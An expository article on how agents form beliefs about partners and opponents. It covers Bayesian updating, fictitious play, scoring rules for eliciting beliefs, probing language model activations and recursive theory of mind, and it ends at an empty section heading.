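# How Agents Model Partners and Opponents, and Whether Their Stated Beliefs Match Their Behaviour

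## What a belief about another agent is, and how it can be measured

An agent that acts among others usually has to choose before it knows everything relevant. A poker player cannot see the other hands, and a driver joining a motorway does not know whether the car behind will make room. In game theory and artificial intelligence, a belief is a probability distribution over whatever the agent cannot see. Agent modelling, often called "opponent modelling" in the literature, means forming such beliefs about other agents, mostly from their past actions. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) trace the name "opponent modelling" to early research on competitive games such as chess. They prefer "agent modelling" because it is neutral, and the other agent may well be a partner.

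Researchers disagree about whether an agent should form beliefs about a partner in the same way as beliefs about an opponent, and about whether the beliefs an agent reports are the ones it acts on. Economists have studied reported beliefs for decades in laboratory experiments with paid volunteers, and computer scientists now study them in language models, the systems behind chatbots. Both disagreements depend on a few exact definitions and on how to measure beliefs inside a person's head or a neural network.

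### Games, policies and best responses

The simplest model of an encounter is the normal-form game, which consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a reward for each player for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time. Each follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the player can be in. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, one policy is to play each action with probability one third. When the same game repeats, the situation includes the history, so a policy can depend on earlier moves. Tit-for-Tat, for instance, cooperates if the other player cooperated last time and defects if the other player defected.

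Whether another agent is a partner or an opponent depends on how the agents' rewards relate. In a common-payoff game, such as the card game Hanabi, all players receive the same reward. In a zero-sum game, such as rock-paper-scissors, the rewards always add up to zero, so if there are two players, one's gain is the other's loss. Mixed-motive games lie in between. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players lose 1 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect, yet each does better by defecting whatever the other does.

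*VS-Bench* (2025), a set of strategic tests for models that handle images as well as text, defines mixed-motive games as those with rewards that are neither identical nor zero-sum. Taken literally, this definition is slightly too broad, because doubling one player's rewards in the cooperative card game Hanabi would make it mixed-motive without changing what any player wants. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) offers a more useful classification, based on whether the players' payoffs rise and fall together, which runs from pure common interest to pure conflict. In a standard taxonomy of small two-player games, the vast majority are common-interest or mixed-motive, although research on learning agents has leaned towards games of pure conflict.

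A constant-sum game is a zero-sum game in disguise. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had students play this one sixty times (Player 1's points come first in each cell):

| | Player 2 plays Green | Player 2 plays Red |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays Green** | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| **Player 1 plays Red** | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

The two payoffs in every cell add up to 8. Subtracting 4 from each payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's incentives.

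The same game illustrates a best response, which is the action with the highest expected payoff given a belief about what the others will do. Let *p* be Player 1's belief that Player 2 will play Green. Then Green earns Player 1 an expected 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 3*p* points, and Red earns 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 2*p*. Green is better whenever *p* is above 0.4, so a Player 1 who thinks Green slightly less likely than not has the same best response as one who is certain of it. This makes it hard to infer beliefs from actions. It also makes rival theories of belief hard to tell apart, and Nyarko and Schotter chose the game partly for that reason, since any difference that still shows up is more persuasive.

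### What the belief is about

The most familiar beliefs about another agent concern hidden information, such as the cards it holds. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, gave language models a simplified poker game in which three players each hold one card from a deck of twenty. Before anyone bets, a player's belief about either opponent's card is uniform over the nineteen cards it has not seen, and this belief should shift as the betting proceeds.

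An agent can also be unsure of the other's policy. There are infinitely many possible policies, so a common approach is to consider a short list of candidates. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, call these candidates types. Each type is a complete programme that maps the history of play to a probability for every action. The agent assigns a probability to each type, raises it for types that predicted the observed actions well, and plans against the resulting mixture. The economist John Harsanyi introduced types in 1967 to analyse games in which players lack information about one another. The idea was controversial at the time because it assumed that players know the true distribution of types before they start. A broader concern in practice is that the true policy may not be on the list at all.

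Finally, an agent can have beliefs about the other agent's beliefs. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, separate this case from the last with a game of hide-and-seek. On each of fifty rounds, both players pick one of two actions. The seeker wins a point if the picks match, and the hider wins it if they differ. The researchers built the opponents from explicit formulas, so on every round the simulator contains both the probability *q* that the opponent will pick action 1 and the probability *b* that the opponent assigns to the player picking action 1. They can ask a language model to estimate both and measure the squared error of each estimate.

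The same *b* can go with a high or a low *q*, depending on the opponent's role. If *b* is 0.9, an opponent who is seeking wants to pick action 1, so *q* is high, while an opponent who is hiding wants to avoid it, so *q* is low. A player can also forecast *q* fairly well by counting past actions, without any notion of *b*, so good predictions don't show that the player models the opponent's mind. Some of the opponents that Xie and colleagues used are ordered by how deeply they model the player. The simplest only learns which action the player tends to pick. The next two model a player who is itself learning, which is recursive theory of mind to a depth of one or two.

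### Reading an action with Bayes' rule

In Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards except their own, which they learn about from one another's hints. Suppose a player thinks there is a 0.3 chance that one of their cards is playable, meaning that it can go on the table now and score. A partner then uses a turn to hint at that card. Apart from what the hint says about the card's colour or number, how much should the partner's choice to hint at it change the player's estimate of 0.3?

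We can calculate the answer with Bayes' rule using two more numbers, the probability *h*₁ that the partner would hint at the card if it were playable and the probability *h*₀ that the partner would hint at it if it were not.

P(playable, given the hint) = 0.3*h*₁ / (0.3*h*₁ + 0.7*h*₀)

| Policy the player assumes | *h*₁ | *h*₀ | Belief after the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner hints at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
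| The partner favours playable cards | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| The partner hints only at playable cards | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| The partner favours cards that are not playable | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.10 |

In the second row, the calculation is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14). Working in odds is quicker. The prior odds are 3 to 7, and a hint is four times as likely for a playable card (the likelihood ratio), so the odds become 12 to 7. Sobotka and colleagues use the logarithm of this ratio as the standard when they test whether a language model revises its beliefs by the right amount after an opponent's move.

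The rows differ only in the policy that the player assumes. The card, the prior and the hint are the same in each, yet the belief ranges from 0.10 to 1. A player can infer hidden information from an action only through a belief about the policy behind it, and any error in that belief carries over to the inference. For example, a player who assumes the policy in the second row when the partner hints at random will be 63% confident but right 30% of the time. Partners can prevent this by agreeing beforehand on what a hint means, but an opponent has good reason not to make such an agreement.

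A player who is unsure of its partner's policy has to update its beliefs about the card and the policy together, because each update depends on the other belief. Suppose it gives equal weight to the random partner in the first row and the helpful one in the second. Averaged over the two policies, the probability of a hint is 0.65 if the card is playable and 0.35 if it is not, so after a hint the player's belief that the card is playable is 0.44. The hint also changes the player's belief about the partner. A random partner hints at this card half the time and a helpful one only 38% of the time, because most cards are not playable, so the weight on "helpful" falls from 0.50 to 0.43.

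Maintaining a belief is much harder when there is more than one agent. A robot alone in a maze can keep an exact belief about where it is if it knows how its movements and sensors work. Albrecht and colleagues explain in their textbook that a robot among other agents must also infer what the others have seen and done, which requires knowing their sensors and policies. Learning agents typically don't know the other agents' sensors or policies.

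### Inferring a belief from behaviour

Any belief that a researcher records is an estimate. In *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, Rutström and Wilcox (2008) call the belief that determines what a player does the "latent belief". They treat even the player's own statement as an estimate of it, because people may have no conscious access to what inclined them to act and may have to guess at it, as an observer would.

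The oldest way to estimate an agent's belief is to infer it from a choice. For example, two hunters decide separately whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Stag yields 4 if the other hunter also chooses Stag and 0 otherwise, while Hare always yields 3. A hunter who believes with probability *p* that the other will choose Stag expects 4*p* from Stag, so choosing Hare makes sense only if 4*p* is at most 3. If a hunter chooses Hare, we can therefore infer that *p* is at most 3/4, provided that the hunter is choosing a best response and cares about exactly these payoffs.

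This gives a bound on *p*, not an exact value, and the bound depends heavily on the second proviso. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that actions depend on preferences as well as beliefs. A cautious hunter might value a payoff at its square root. Stag is then worth 2*p* and Hare about 1.73, so the dividing line moves from 0.75 to about 0.87. An observer who sees this hunter choose Hare and assumes the hunter is indifferent to risk will conclude that *p* is at most 0.75, when it may be 0.85.

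Observing more choices narrows the range in which an agent's belief could lie. If the stakes vary while the evidence stays fixed, a coherent agent will take the risky action when the break-even probability is below its belief and refuse when it is above. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models this way, using nine settings of the stakes with break-even probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. A model that acts at 0.6 and refuses at 0.7 has a "decision-revealed" belief between the two. The models were judging an event in a small data set, but the method also applies to beliefs about another agent's move. GPT-5.5, allowed a medium amount of reasoning, switched cleanly once every time. Qwen 3.6, a smaller model answering without reasoning, did so in only 44.5% of the hardest cases. In the rest, its choices flipped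 back and forth, which no single belief can explain if the model is assumed to choose with perfect consistency.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for inconsistency instead. They give a model sixteen questions and decisions about each case, then fit one hidden number between 0 and 1 that best accounts for the answers. In one of their settings, the cases come from Werewolf, a party game of secret roles, and the unknown is whether a given player is the werewolf. They let the likelihood of each decision rise with the hidden number along its own curve, so the observer doesn't need to know in advance how the model weighs the stakes.

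Another tradition ignores the agent's choice altogether and computes the belief from what the *opponent* has done. In fictitious play, a learning rule from 1951, a player treats the opponent as a fixed lottery over actions, takes the past frequencies as the odds, and plays a best response to them. The weighted version lets old rounds fade. The latest round counts 1, the one before it counts γ, the one before that γ², and so on:

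belief in Green = (total weight of the rounds in which the opponent played Green) / (total weight of all rounds)

With γ = 1 this is ordinary fictitious play. With γ = 0 only the last round counts, which economists call Cournot beliefs. Suppose that in Nyarko and Schotter's game the opponent has played Green three times and then Red:

| Round | Opponent's action | Weight, γ = 1 | Weight, γ = 0.5 | Weight, γ = 0 |
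|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 | Green | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | Green | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Red | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Belief in Green** | | **0.75** | **0.47** | **0** |
| **Player 1's best response** | | **Green** | **Green** | **Red** |

The same four rounds of evidence lead to three quite different beliefs. Two of them are above 0.4 and so lead to the same action, which means we could not tell from Player 1's next move which of those two beliefs it held.

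Fictitious players assume that their opponent chooses actions with fixed probabilities. This is false whenever the opponent is learning too, but sometimes the error does little harm. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues' textbook, two fictitious players at rock-paper-scissors open with the same move. Both play Rock once, Paper three times, Scissors five times, then Rock again, in ever longer runs, so neither is choosing with fixed probabilities. Yet the running frequencies of their moves approach one third each, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium (a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others). Under fictitious play, the frequencies converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of actions. This long-run convergence does not guarantee that a player's belief in any particular round is a good forecast.

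Both traditions call the beliefs they compute "inferred", but they infer them from different data. Rutström and Wilcox compute beliefs from the opponent's past actions using an assumed rule such as weighted fictitious play, although they use the player's own choices to estimate the rule's settings, including γ. Sun and colleagues and Smolin and Wilder instead fit beliefs to the agent's own responses, with no account of how the agent arrived at them. The two methods can give different results for the player in the table. With γ = 1, the history implies a belief of 0.75 in Green, but if the player now chooses Red, that choice implies a belief of at most 0.4. The player may forget quickly, have spotted a pattern, or not have chosen a best response. A finding that stated beliefs predict play better or worse than "inferred" ones is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the inferred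 beliefs came from the opponent's past actions or the player's own choices.

### Asking for the belief

The direct method is to ask. Economists call the answer an elicited or stated belief, and they usually pay for accuracy, since a careless answer otherwise costs nothing. The standard payment is the quadratic scoring rule. A player reports a probability *r* that the opponent will play Red. In the version that both Nyarko and Schotter and Rutström and Wilcox used, the player earns, in cents,

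10 × [1 − (1 − *r*)²] if the opponent plays Red, and 10 × [1 − *r*²] if not.

Suppose the player truly believes that Red has probability *p*. The expected payment is 10 × [1 − *p*(1 − *r*)² − (1 − *p*)*r*²], which rearranges to

10 × [1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²].

The report *r* enters only through the last term, a penalty for the distance between the report and the belief. The penalty is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise, so reporting the actual belief maximises the expected payment. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. Some sensible-looking rewards lack it. For example, if the payment fell in proportion to the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, anyone who thought Red more likely than not would maximise their expected payment by reporting that Red was certain.

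The incentive to report accurately is weak when the report is close to the player's actual belief. A player who believes 0.7 and reports 0.5 loses 0.4 cents on average. Nyarko and Schotter deliberately kept the prediction payments small because they feared that larger ones would tempt pairs of players to make themselves predictable and collect the prediction money rather than play the game as intended. Sixty perfect predictions would have earned $6, compared with average earnings of about $15.

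The argument for truth-telling also assumes that the player is risk-neutral, meaning that they want to maximise expected money. A cautious player may be drawn to reporting 0.5, which earns 7.5 cents whatever happens. Someone with the cautious hunter's square-root utility who believes 0.7 does best to report about 0.65. Rutström and Wilcox note that their subject pool was moderately risk-averse, but think this is unlikely to matter much over a range of ten cents. Nyarko and Schotter saw little sign of players retreating to 0.5. In experiments like these, risk aversion probably shifts reports only modestly towards 0.5.

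Asking players to write down a forecast could also change how they play, since they might then choose more deliberately. Experiments that compare the measures can test whether this happens and whether people act on the beliefs they state. Because asking might affect play, Rutström and Wilcox included a less intrusive procedure, in which players named the action they thought more likely and received no reward for doing so. This shows only whether a player thinks an action's probability is above or below one half.

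Sun and colleagues link scoring rules to choices using a theorem that the quadratic penalty equals a sum of small yes-or-no bets, one for every possible break-even probability. Reporting 0.63 is in effect accepting every bet that breaks even below 0.63 and refusing every bet that breaks even above it. A rational agent's choices must therefore switch at the probability it reports. If they switch elsewhere, the report and the choices do not both reflect the same belief.

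Payment is harder to justify with language models. The quadratic rule works on people because people like money. Yamin and colleagues consider it a strong and hardly defensible assumption that a language model has any specific utility, and a score promised in a prompt gives the model no actual payment. Sun and colleagues still ask for beliefs under the quadratic rule, but do not treat the reply as the model's true belief. With a language model, unlike with students, an experimenter can ask for the belief in one conversation and the decision in a fresh one, so the question cannot influence the decision. However, the belief stated in one conversation is not guaranteed to guide the decision in the other.

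### Decoding a belief from a model's activations

When a language model reads a prompt, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called its activations or hidden state. Researchers with access to these numbers can try to read a belief from them instead of asking the model. They usually use a probe, a small separate predictor that takes the hidden state as input.

Sobotka and colleagues had three open models play thousands of games in which the experimenters knew the hidden facts, such as the opponent's card or how likely the opponent was to play each action. They recorded the model's hidden state at the last word of the prompt, just before it chose its move. Then they trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, to predict the hidden fact. They kept the language model frozen and tested the probe on games that were not used to train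 it. For comparison, they also asked the model the same question in words.

A probe is trained to predict the truth rather than the model's beliefs, because no one has labels for those beliefs. Yamin and colleagues object that training on the true answers adds outside information, which makes it hard to call the probe's output the model's own belief. A powerful probe could also compute the answer itself from raw facts repeated in the hidden state, so Sobotka and colleagues use linear probes to limit this. They also trained an equally simple predictor directly on the visible facts of the game. This predictor did almost as well as the probe on the opponent's action probabilities, which are little more than a tally of past moves. On the opponent's type and the game's Nash equilibrium, it stayed near chance while the probe did better. The evidence that the model itself has done some inference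 is therefore good for the opponent's type and the equilibrium, but weak for the action probabilities.

Even a sound decoding shows only that the information is present in the model's hidden state. The model may not use it to choose a move, and Sobotka and colleagues define a decoded belief without requiring that it does. To test whether the model uses the information, they alter the hidden state along the direction the probe found and check whether the move changes, or compare the model's payoff with what a best response to the decoded belief would have earned.

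## The view that one method serves for partners and opponents

In the Hanabi example, the player applied Bayes' rule using a prior and two probabilities that described the partner's policy. The player would have needed the same three quantities if the hint had come from an opponent. On one view, this holds for beliefs about other agents in general. The other agent's goals are facts about it, like the cards it holds, and they help the player predict what it will do. The player's own goals matter only afterwards, when the player chooses an action.

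There is also a practical argument for a single method. An agent with separate methods for partners and opponents would have to know which it was facing before it could start learning. In a negotiation, the other side is partly a partner and partly an opponent, and the agent is often still trying to learn the other side's intentions.

### Reasoning about reasoning

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Researchers grade it by depth. An order-0 agent attributes no mental states to others and only tracks what they do. An order-1 agent models others as order-0 agents, an order-2 agent allows that they may be order-1 agents, and so on. A "k-ToM" agent can reason up to order *k*.

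Matching pennies, a coin version of the hide-and-seek game in Xie and colleagues' experiment, shows how this works. The seeker wants the two coins to match, and the hider wants them to differ.

An order-0 hider keeps a single number, the probability that the seeker will play Heads. In the model of de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, each round moves this number part of the way towards what just happened:

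- after Heads, new belief = (1 − λ) × old belief + λ
- after Tails, new belief = (1 − λ) × old belief

Here λ is the agent's learning speed, between 0 and 1. The rule works much like weighted fictitious play, with 1 − λ in place of γ. The hider then plays whichever coin it thinks the seeker is less likely to play.

An order-1 seeker looks at the same history from the hider's side. It recalls its own moves, works out what an order-0 hider would now expect, predicts the hider's coin and plays the same one. An order-2 hider runs through the seeker's whole calculation and plays the opposite of the result. Suppose that the hider starts with a belief of 0.6 in Heads, that the seeker guesses this correctly, and that λ is 0.5:

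| Round | Hider's belief that the seeker plays Heads | Order-0 hider plays | Order-1 seeker plays | Order-2 hider would play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | Tails | Tails | Heads |
| 2 | 0.30 | Heads | Heads | Tails |
| 3 | 0.65 | Tails | Tails | Heads |

The order-1 seeker beats the order-0 hider every time. An order-2 hider would beat that seeker every time, as long as the seeker kept reasoning at order 1. With only two coins, the choices soon repeat. An order-3 seeker would copy the order-2 hider, and an order-4 hider would do the opposite, which is what the order-0 hider plays.

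An agent does not know the other's order of theory of mind in advance, so it needs a belief about that too. In the model of de Weerd and colleagues, an agent has a confidence level for each order above 0, which correct predictions can raise and wrong ones lower. With λ at 0.5, a seeker's confidence in order-1 reasoning that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.4 after one round against an order-2 hider and to 0.2 after two, and the seeker relies more and more on the frequencies of the hider's past choices. Confidence in an order rises only if no lower order made the same correct prediction, so agents are slow to attribute higher-order reasoning to others.

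In the cooperative version of the game, the only change is that the hider is also rewarded for matching. A hider who expects Heads with probability 0.6 now plays Heads. The order-1 seeker predicts this and plays Heads too, the hider's probability for Heads rises to 0.8, and the two match from then on. The seeker follows the same steps as before, but uses a different payoff for the hider when predicting its move. The order-0 hider's forecasts, which were wrong in every round of the competitive game, are now right in every round.

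Two order-0 players can fail to match even when both want to. Suppose one expects the other to play Heads with probability 0.6, and the other expects Heads with probability 0.4. The first plays Heads and the second plays Tails. Each then shifts towards the other's last choice, so they swap choices and keep missing each other. If either were an order-1 player with a correct idea of the other's belief, it would predict the other's next choice and they would match at once.

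### The same recursion in competition and cooperation

Much of the research on this recursion began with the question of why social intelligence evolved. According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, it evolved because it helps individuals deceive and manipulate their rivals. According to the Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis, named after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, it evolved because it helps them cooperate. If one method serves for both rivalry and cooperation, both hypotheses could be right.

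De Weerd and colleagues tested the Machiavellian hypothesis by simulating four zero-sum games, three of them versions of rock-paper-scissors. In the fourth, Limited Bidding, each player has five tokens numbered 1 to 5 and bids one in each of five rounds. Random play guarantees an average score of zero in all four games, so an agent can do better only by predicting its opponent. The researchers matched each agent against an opponent one order below it, for every combination of learning speeds in steps of 0.02. In the rock-paper-scissors games, each pair played 20 games in a row, and they averaged the results over 500 such series.

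In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, order-1 agents had a positive average score against order-0 opponents whenever their learning speed was above 0.1. Order-2 agents did nearly as well against order-1 opponents. Order-3 agents were only slightly ahead of order-2 opponents. Order-4 agents had no advantage over order-3 opponents, and the faster learner tended to win. The results were much the same in Limited Bidding and in a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors, although the researchers had suspected that three actions might be too few for deep reasoning to help.

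They traced the limit to the weaker player's confusion. When an order-3 agent starts to outguess an order-2 opponent, the opponent's predictions all fail, so it loses confidence and goes back to tracking frequencies. The order-3 agent adjusts to exploit this, the opponent recognises the adjustment, and its confidence returns. These changes make the opponent hard to model. Theory of mind also helped less in the third version of rock-paper-scissors, where each action loses to two others, because an opponent with two equally good replies, as is often the case, is harder to predict.

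For cooperation, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, in *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, gave a Sender and a Receiver one token each on a three-by-three grid. Only the Sender knows where the two tokens must end up. It moves first, and its path across the grid is the only message it can send. Afterwards, both learn whether they succeeded, but the Receiver does not find out what the right square was. The researchers counted the failures before a pair had succeeded with all 56 possible pairs of targets:

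| Orders of the two agents | Failures if the Sender prefers short paths | Failures if it prefers short paths through the Receiver's target |
|---|---|---|
| Sender 0, Receiver 0 | 771 | 776 |
| Sender 1, Receiver 0 | 221 | 225 |
| Sender 0, Receiver 1 | 49 | 7 |
| Sender 1, Receiver 1 | 139 | 85 |
| Sender 2, Receiver 1 | 52 | 0 |

Order-0 pairs did worse than chance because the Sender and Receiver drew opposite conclusions from each failure. The Sender expected the Receiver to respond to the same path with the same square next time, while the Receiver had just ruled that square out. An order-1 Receiver infers that the Sender now expects the same square, and goes there again. When the Sender prefers paths through the Receiver's target, an order-1 Receiver can also guess the target from a path it has never seen. An order-2 Sender anticipates this guess and avoids ambiguous paths, which eliminates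 the failures.

This perfect score depends on the Receiver knowing which paths the Sender prefers, and the modellers supplied that knowledge. The table also shows that more reasoning can make performance worse. Two order-1 agents failed more often than an order-0 Sender with an order-1 Receiver, because each wrongly treated its partner as order-0.

The agents in the communication game differed slightly from those in the competitive games. They modelled each other recursively and weighed the orders by confidence, but de Weerd and colleagues rewrote the rules for updating beliefs to suit the Sender and the Receiver. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) made a cleaner comparison in *Theory of Mind* by putting the same agents into one game of each kind. The competitive game was hide-and-seek, and the cooperative one was battle of the sexes, in which two players gain by making the same choice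 but disagree about which choice is better. The agents had orders from 0 to 4, and an agent that could face more than one order learned the other player's order from its behaviour. The researchers ran each of the 25 pairings 500 times and compared payoffs after 512 rounds.

In hide-and-seek, the higher-order agent did better in every unequal pairing, though its advantage was smaller when the difference in order was large. In battle of the sexes, the less sophisticated player was not at a disadvantage. Two order-0 agents failed to coordinate, as did two order-1 agents, but almost every other pairing did well, and order-1 agents earned the most of all when paired with a more sophisticated partner.

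The model's agents follow the same rule in both games and always assume that the other agent is less sophisticated than themselves, so two order-2 agents are bound to be wrong about each other. In hide-and-seek, each nearly always concluded that the other was of order 1, and their forecasts were no better than chance. In battle of the sexes, one came to believe that its partner was of order 0 and the other that its partner was of order 1. They then behaved like a mixed pair, and they forecast accurately and coordinated well.

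Devaine and colleagues also simulated evolution by letting each type of agent multiply according to its average payoff. Under pure competition, the most sophisticated type took over. Under pure cooperation, the population settled at about two-thirds order-2 agents and one-third order-1 agents. Adding simple reward-driven learners and agents that always played an equilibrium policy changed little, except when encounters were very short. So one method can serve in both settings, but the most useful depth of reasoning depends on whether the agents share interests.

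### Negotiation and unpredictability

Negotiators have both shared and competing interests, and some researchers think negotiation is where higher orders of theory of mind are most needed. In *Negotiating with other minds*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) studied negotiation using a board game called Colored Trails. Each player starts in the middle of a five-by-five board of coloured squares and moves towards a goal, using one chip of the right colour for every step. A player scores 100 points per step towards the goal, 500 for reaching it and 50 for each unused chip. Trading chips can help both players reach their goals, but the players also compete for spare chips. They take turns making offers, and neither knows the other's goal at first.

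First-order theory of mind helped only a little in this game, while second-order theory of mind helped a great deal. A player's offers reveal something about what it needs, so a first-order agent can use them to work out its partner's goal. A second-order agent can also choose its own offers to reveal its interests to a partner that reasons this way. When de Weerd and colleagues had people negotiate with these agents, the people used second-order reasoning without prompting if the agent could use it too.

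In matching pennies a player tries to hide its intentions, whereas here it tries to reveal them. The same recursion works in both cases because the player reasons about how the other will interpret its actions. This is probably the best support for the view in this line of research, because negotiators need to hide some intentions and reveal others.

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, offer an explanation for when deeper reasoning helps. They used a version of Colored Trails in which everyone can see all the goals. Two players each make an offer to a third, who accepts the better one or neither, so each offer has to suit the third player and beat the rival's. In one environment, the board, chips and goals stayed the same from game to game. In another, only the goals changed, and in the last, all three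 changed.

Theory of mind brought little benefit when nothing changed and more when the environment was less predictable. An order-0 agent learns which offers the third player tends to accept, and much of this knowledge becomes useless on a new board. An agent that knows the third player is trying to reach a goal can apply that knowledge on any board. This fits the single-method view, because the benefit varied while the mix of shared and opposed interests stayed the same. But because that mix did not vary, the experiment cannot show how much it matters compared with predictability.

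### Versions that learn from data

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton, Szlam and Fergus, 2018) describes an early version of the idea with neural networks. Its agent infers another agent's hidden goal by looking for the goal that would have led its own policy to act as the other did. The paper reports better play in both cooperative and adversarial tasks.

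Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended this approach to beliefs about beliefs. They define an agent's beliefs in two lines:

- order-0 belief = P(state of the world, given what the agent has observed)
- order-*k* belief = P(the other agents' beliefs of order *k* − 1, given what the agent has observed)

The numbering starts with beliefs about the world rather than with tracking others' actions. Neither line includes a reward, so the method is the same for partners and opponents. A neural network learns from recorded games to produce these beliefs, which the agent's policy receives as an extra input.

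Moreno and colleagues found that agents with belief models did better than equally large agents without them, and that higher-order models did better than lower-order ones. Their main test was a game of pure conflict in which two players move around a grid picking up rocks, papers and scissors, each trying to build a collection that beats the other's. The other test was a guessing game in which one player predicts another's choice without affecting it. Neither experiment included partners, although the definition covers them. Rewards are not part of the definition, but they still affect what the network learns, because it learns from recorded games and players with different interests behave differently.

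Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BEDA*, did test one design with both partners and opponents. Their system helps a language model to decide what to say. It starts with a list of facts about the situation. A small, separately trained network reads the conversation and estimates two probabilities for each fact, that it is true and that the listener knows it. The system then selects facts by one of two rules:

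- With an opponent, mention a fact that is almost certainly true and that the listener almost certainly does *not* know.
- With a partner, mention a fact that is almost certainly true and that the listener almost certainly *does* know.

The language model turns the selected facts into a reply. In the adversarial task, a homeowner tries to steer a burglar towards the wrong container. In the cooperative task, two speakers with different lists of friends try to find the friend they have in common. In the third task, a negotiation over camping supplies, the system uses each rule to select one fact.

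With Qwen2.5 14B as the language model, the success rate rose from 80% to 93% in the burglar game and from 56% to 64% in the search for a mutual friend. Most other models also improved in both tasks, although a smaller version of Qwen did slightly worse in the cooperative search. With both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the system reached the best deals of all the methods tested in the negotiation.

Li and colleagues trained a new belief estimator for each task, which weakens the evidence for a common method. The estimators were right 89% of the time in the burglar game, 90% in the friend game and 74% in the negotiation. The same design works in all three, but we do not know whether an estimator trained on opponents would also work on partners. The task is also relatively easy, because the network only has to estimate what the listener knows, not what the listener plans to do.

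The researchers also replaced the trained estimates with random ones. Every language model did worse, by about 10 percentage points on average in the burglar game and 22 in the friend game, so accurate beliefs matter in both. In the burglar game, five of the seven models still did better with random estimates than with none, and the other two lost no more than 3 points. In the friend game, three of the five models did worse with random estimates than with none, by between 15 and 36 points. Even if partners and opponents call for the same kind of estimate, errors in it can lower performance much more with one than with the other.

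### Whether people reason this way, and whether they need to

People don't always seem to play like the agents in these simulations. In *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents*, Verbrugge, de Weerd and Diepgrond (2018) had children and adults play matching pennies and tested which model best fitted each person's choices. Many appeared to use theory of mind, but the best fit was often a simple reactive rule based only on the previous round. Verbrugge and colleagues suggest that people may not use theory of mind mainly to compete.

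It is hard to tell these explanations apart in matching pennies. The order-1 seeker in the table above played Tails, Heads, Tails, but a seeker that ignored the hider and never repeated a coin would have done the same. A confident order-1 seeker with a learning speed above 0.5 always switches coins, because it expects the hider to avoid the seeker's last coin. Simple rules can also be sensible. De Weerd and colleagues found that in games like rock-paper-scissors, agents gained more from remembering an opponent's past actions than from modelling its mind, although this was not so in Limited Bidding.

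Other experiments suggest that people do use theory of mind when the situation calls for it. In *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014), volunteers played repeated games against artificial agents that used theory of mind. Some believed they were playing against one another, while others believed they were gambling as if in a casino. The first group beat the sophisticated agents and the second group lost to them. If both groups had been following the same reactive rule, what they were told should have made no difference. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (2026) reported that most participants in a strategic game adapted to changes in their opponents' sophistication, though some adapted much more than others.

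Cooperation often needs no theory of mind. Wolves and lions can hunt together by following fixed roles and simple cues, and simple punishment can keep a group cooperating even when cooperation is risky. De Weerd and colleagues accept this and claim only that theory of mind helps partners *establish* cooperation faster. Their order-0 pairs of Sender and Receiver also established it eventually. Once a pair has agreed on what a path means, neither agent has any reason to change, and further modelling is unlikely to help.

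Understanding another agent does not make anyone cooperate with it either. Devaine and colleagues note that their agents would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma regardless of their order, because defection gives a higher payoff whatever they predict the other agent will do. But Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that infers what others are like from their behaviour and cooperates with those that seem to be like itself. In their simulations of evolution, cooperation emerged as a result of this agent. This is what we would expect on the single-method view, since whether an agent cooperates depends on what it does with its beliefs.

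In *Cooperation and Deception Recruit Different Subsets of the Theory-of-Mind Network*, Lissek, Peters and colleagues (2008) scanned volunteers as they looked at cartoons of people cooperating with or deceiving one another. The two kinds of story engaged different parts of the brain's theory-of-mind network. This does not necessarily count against a single method, because a story about deception contains a false belief to keep track of, which a story about cooperation need not. The volunteers may have been thinking about different things but drawing their conclusions in the same way.

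A more serious difficulty is that an agent needs some initial belief about what the other wants. In the simulations in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024), overly cautious agents mistook a partner's honest behaviour for a trick and did worse as a result. They had theory of mind, but they applied strategic reasoning to a partner who had no hidden strategy. On the single-method view, such agents use the right procedure but start with the wrong prior about what their partner wants.

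## The view that shared and opposed interests call for different beliefs

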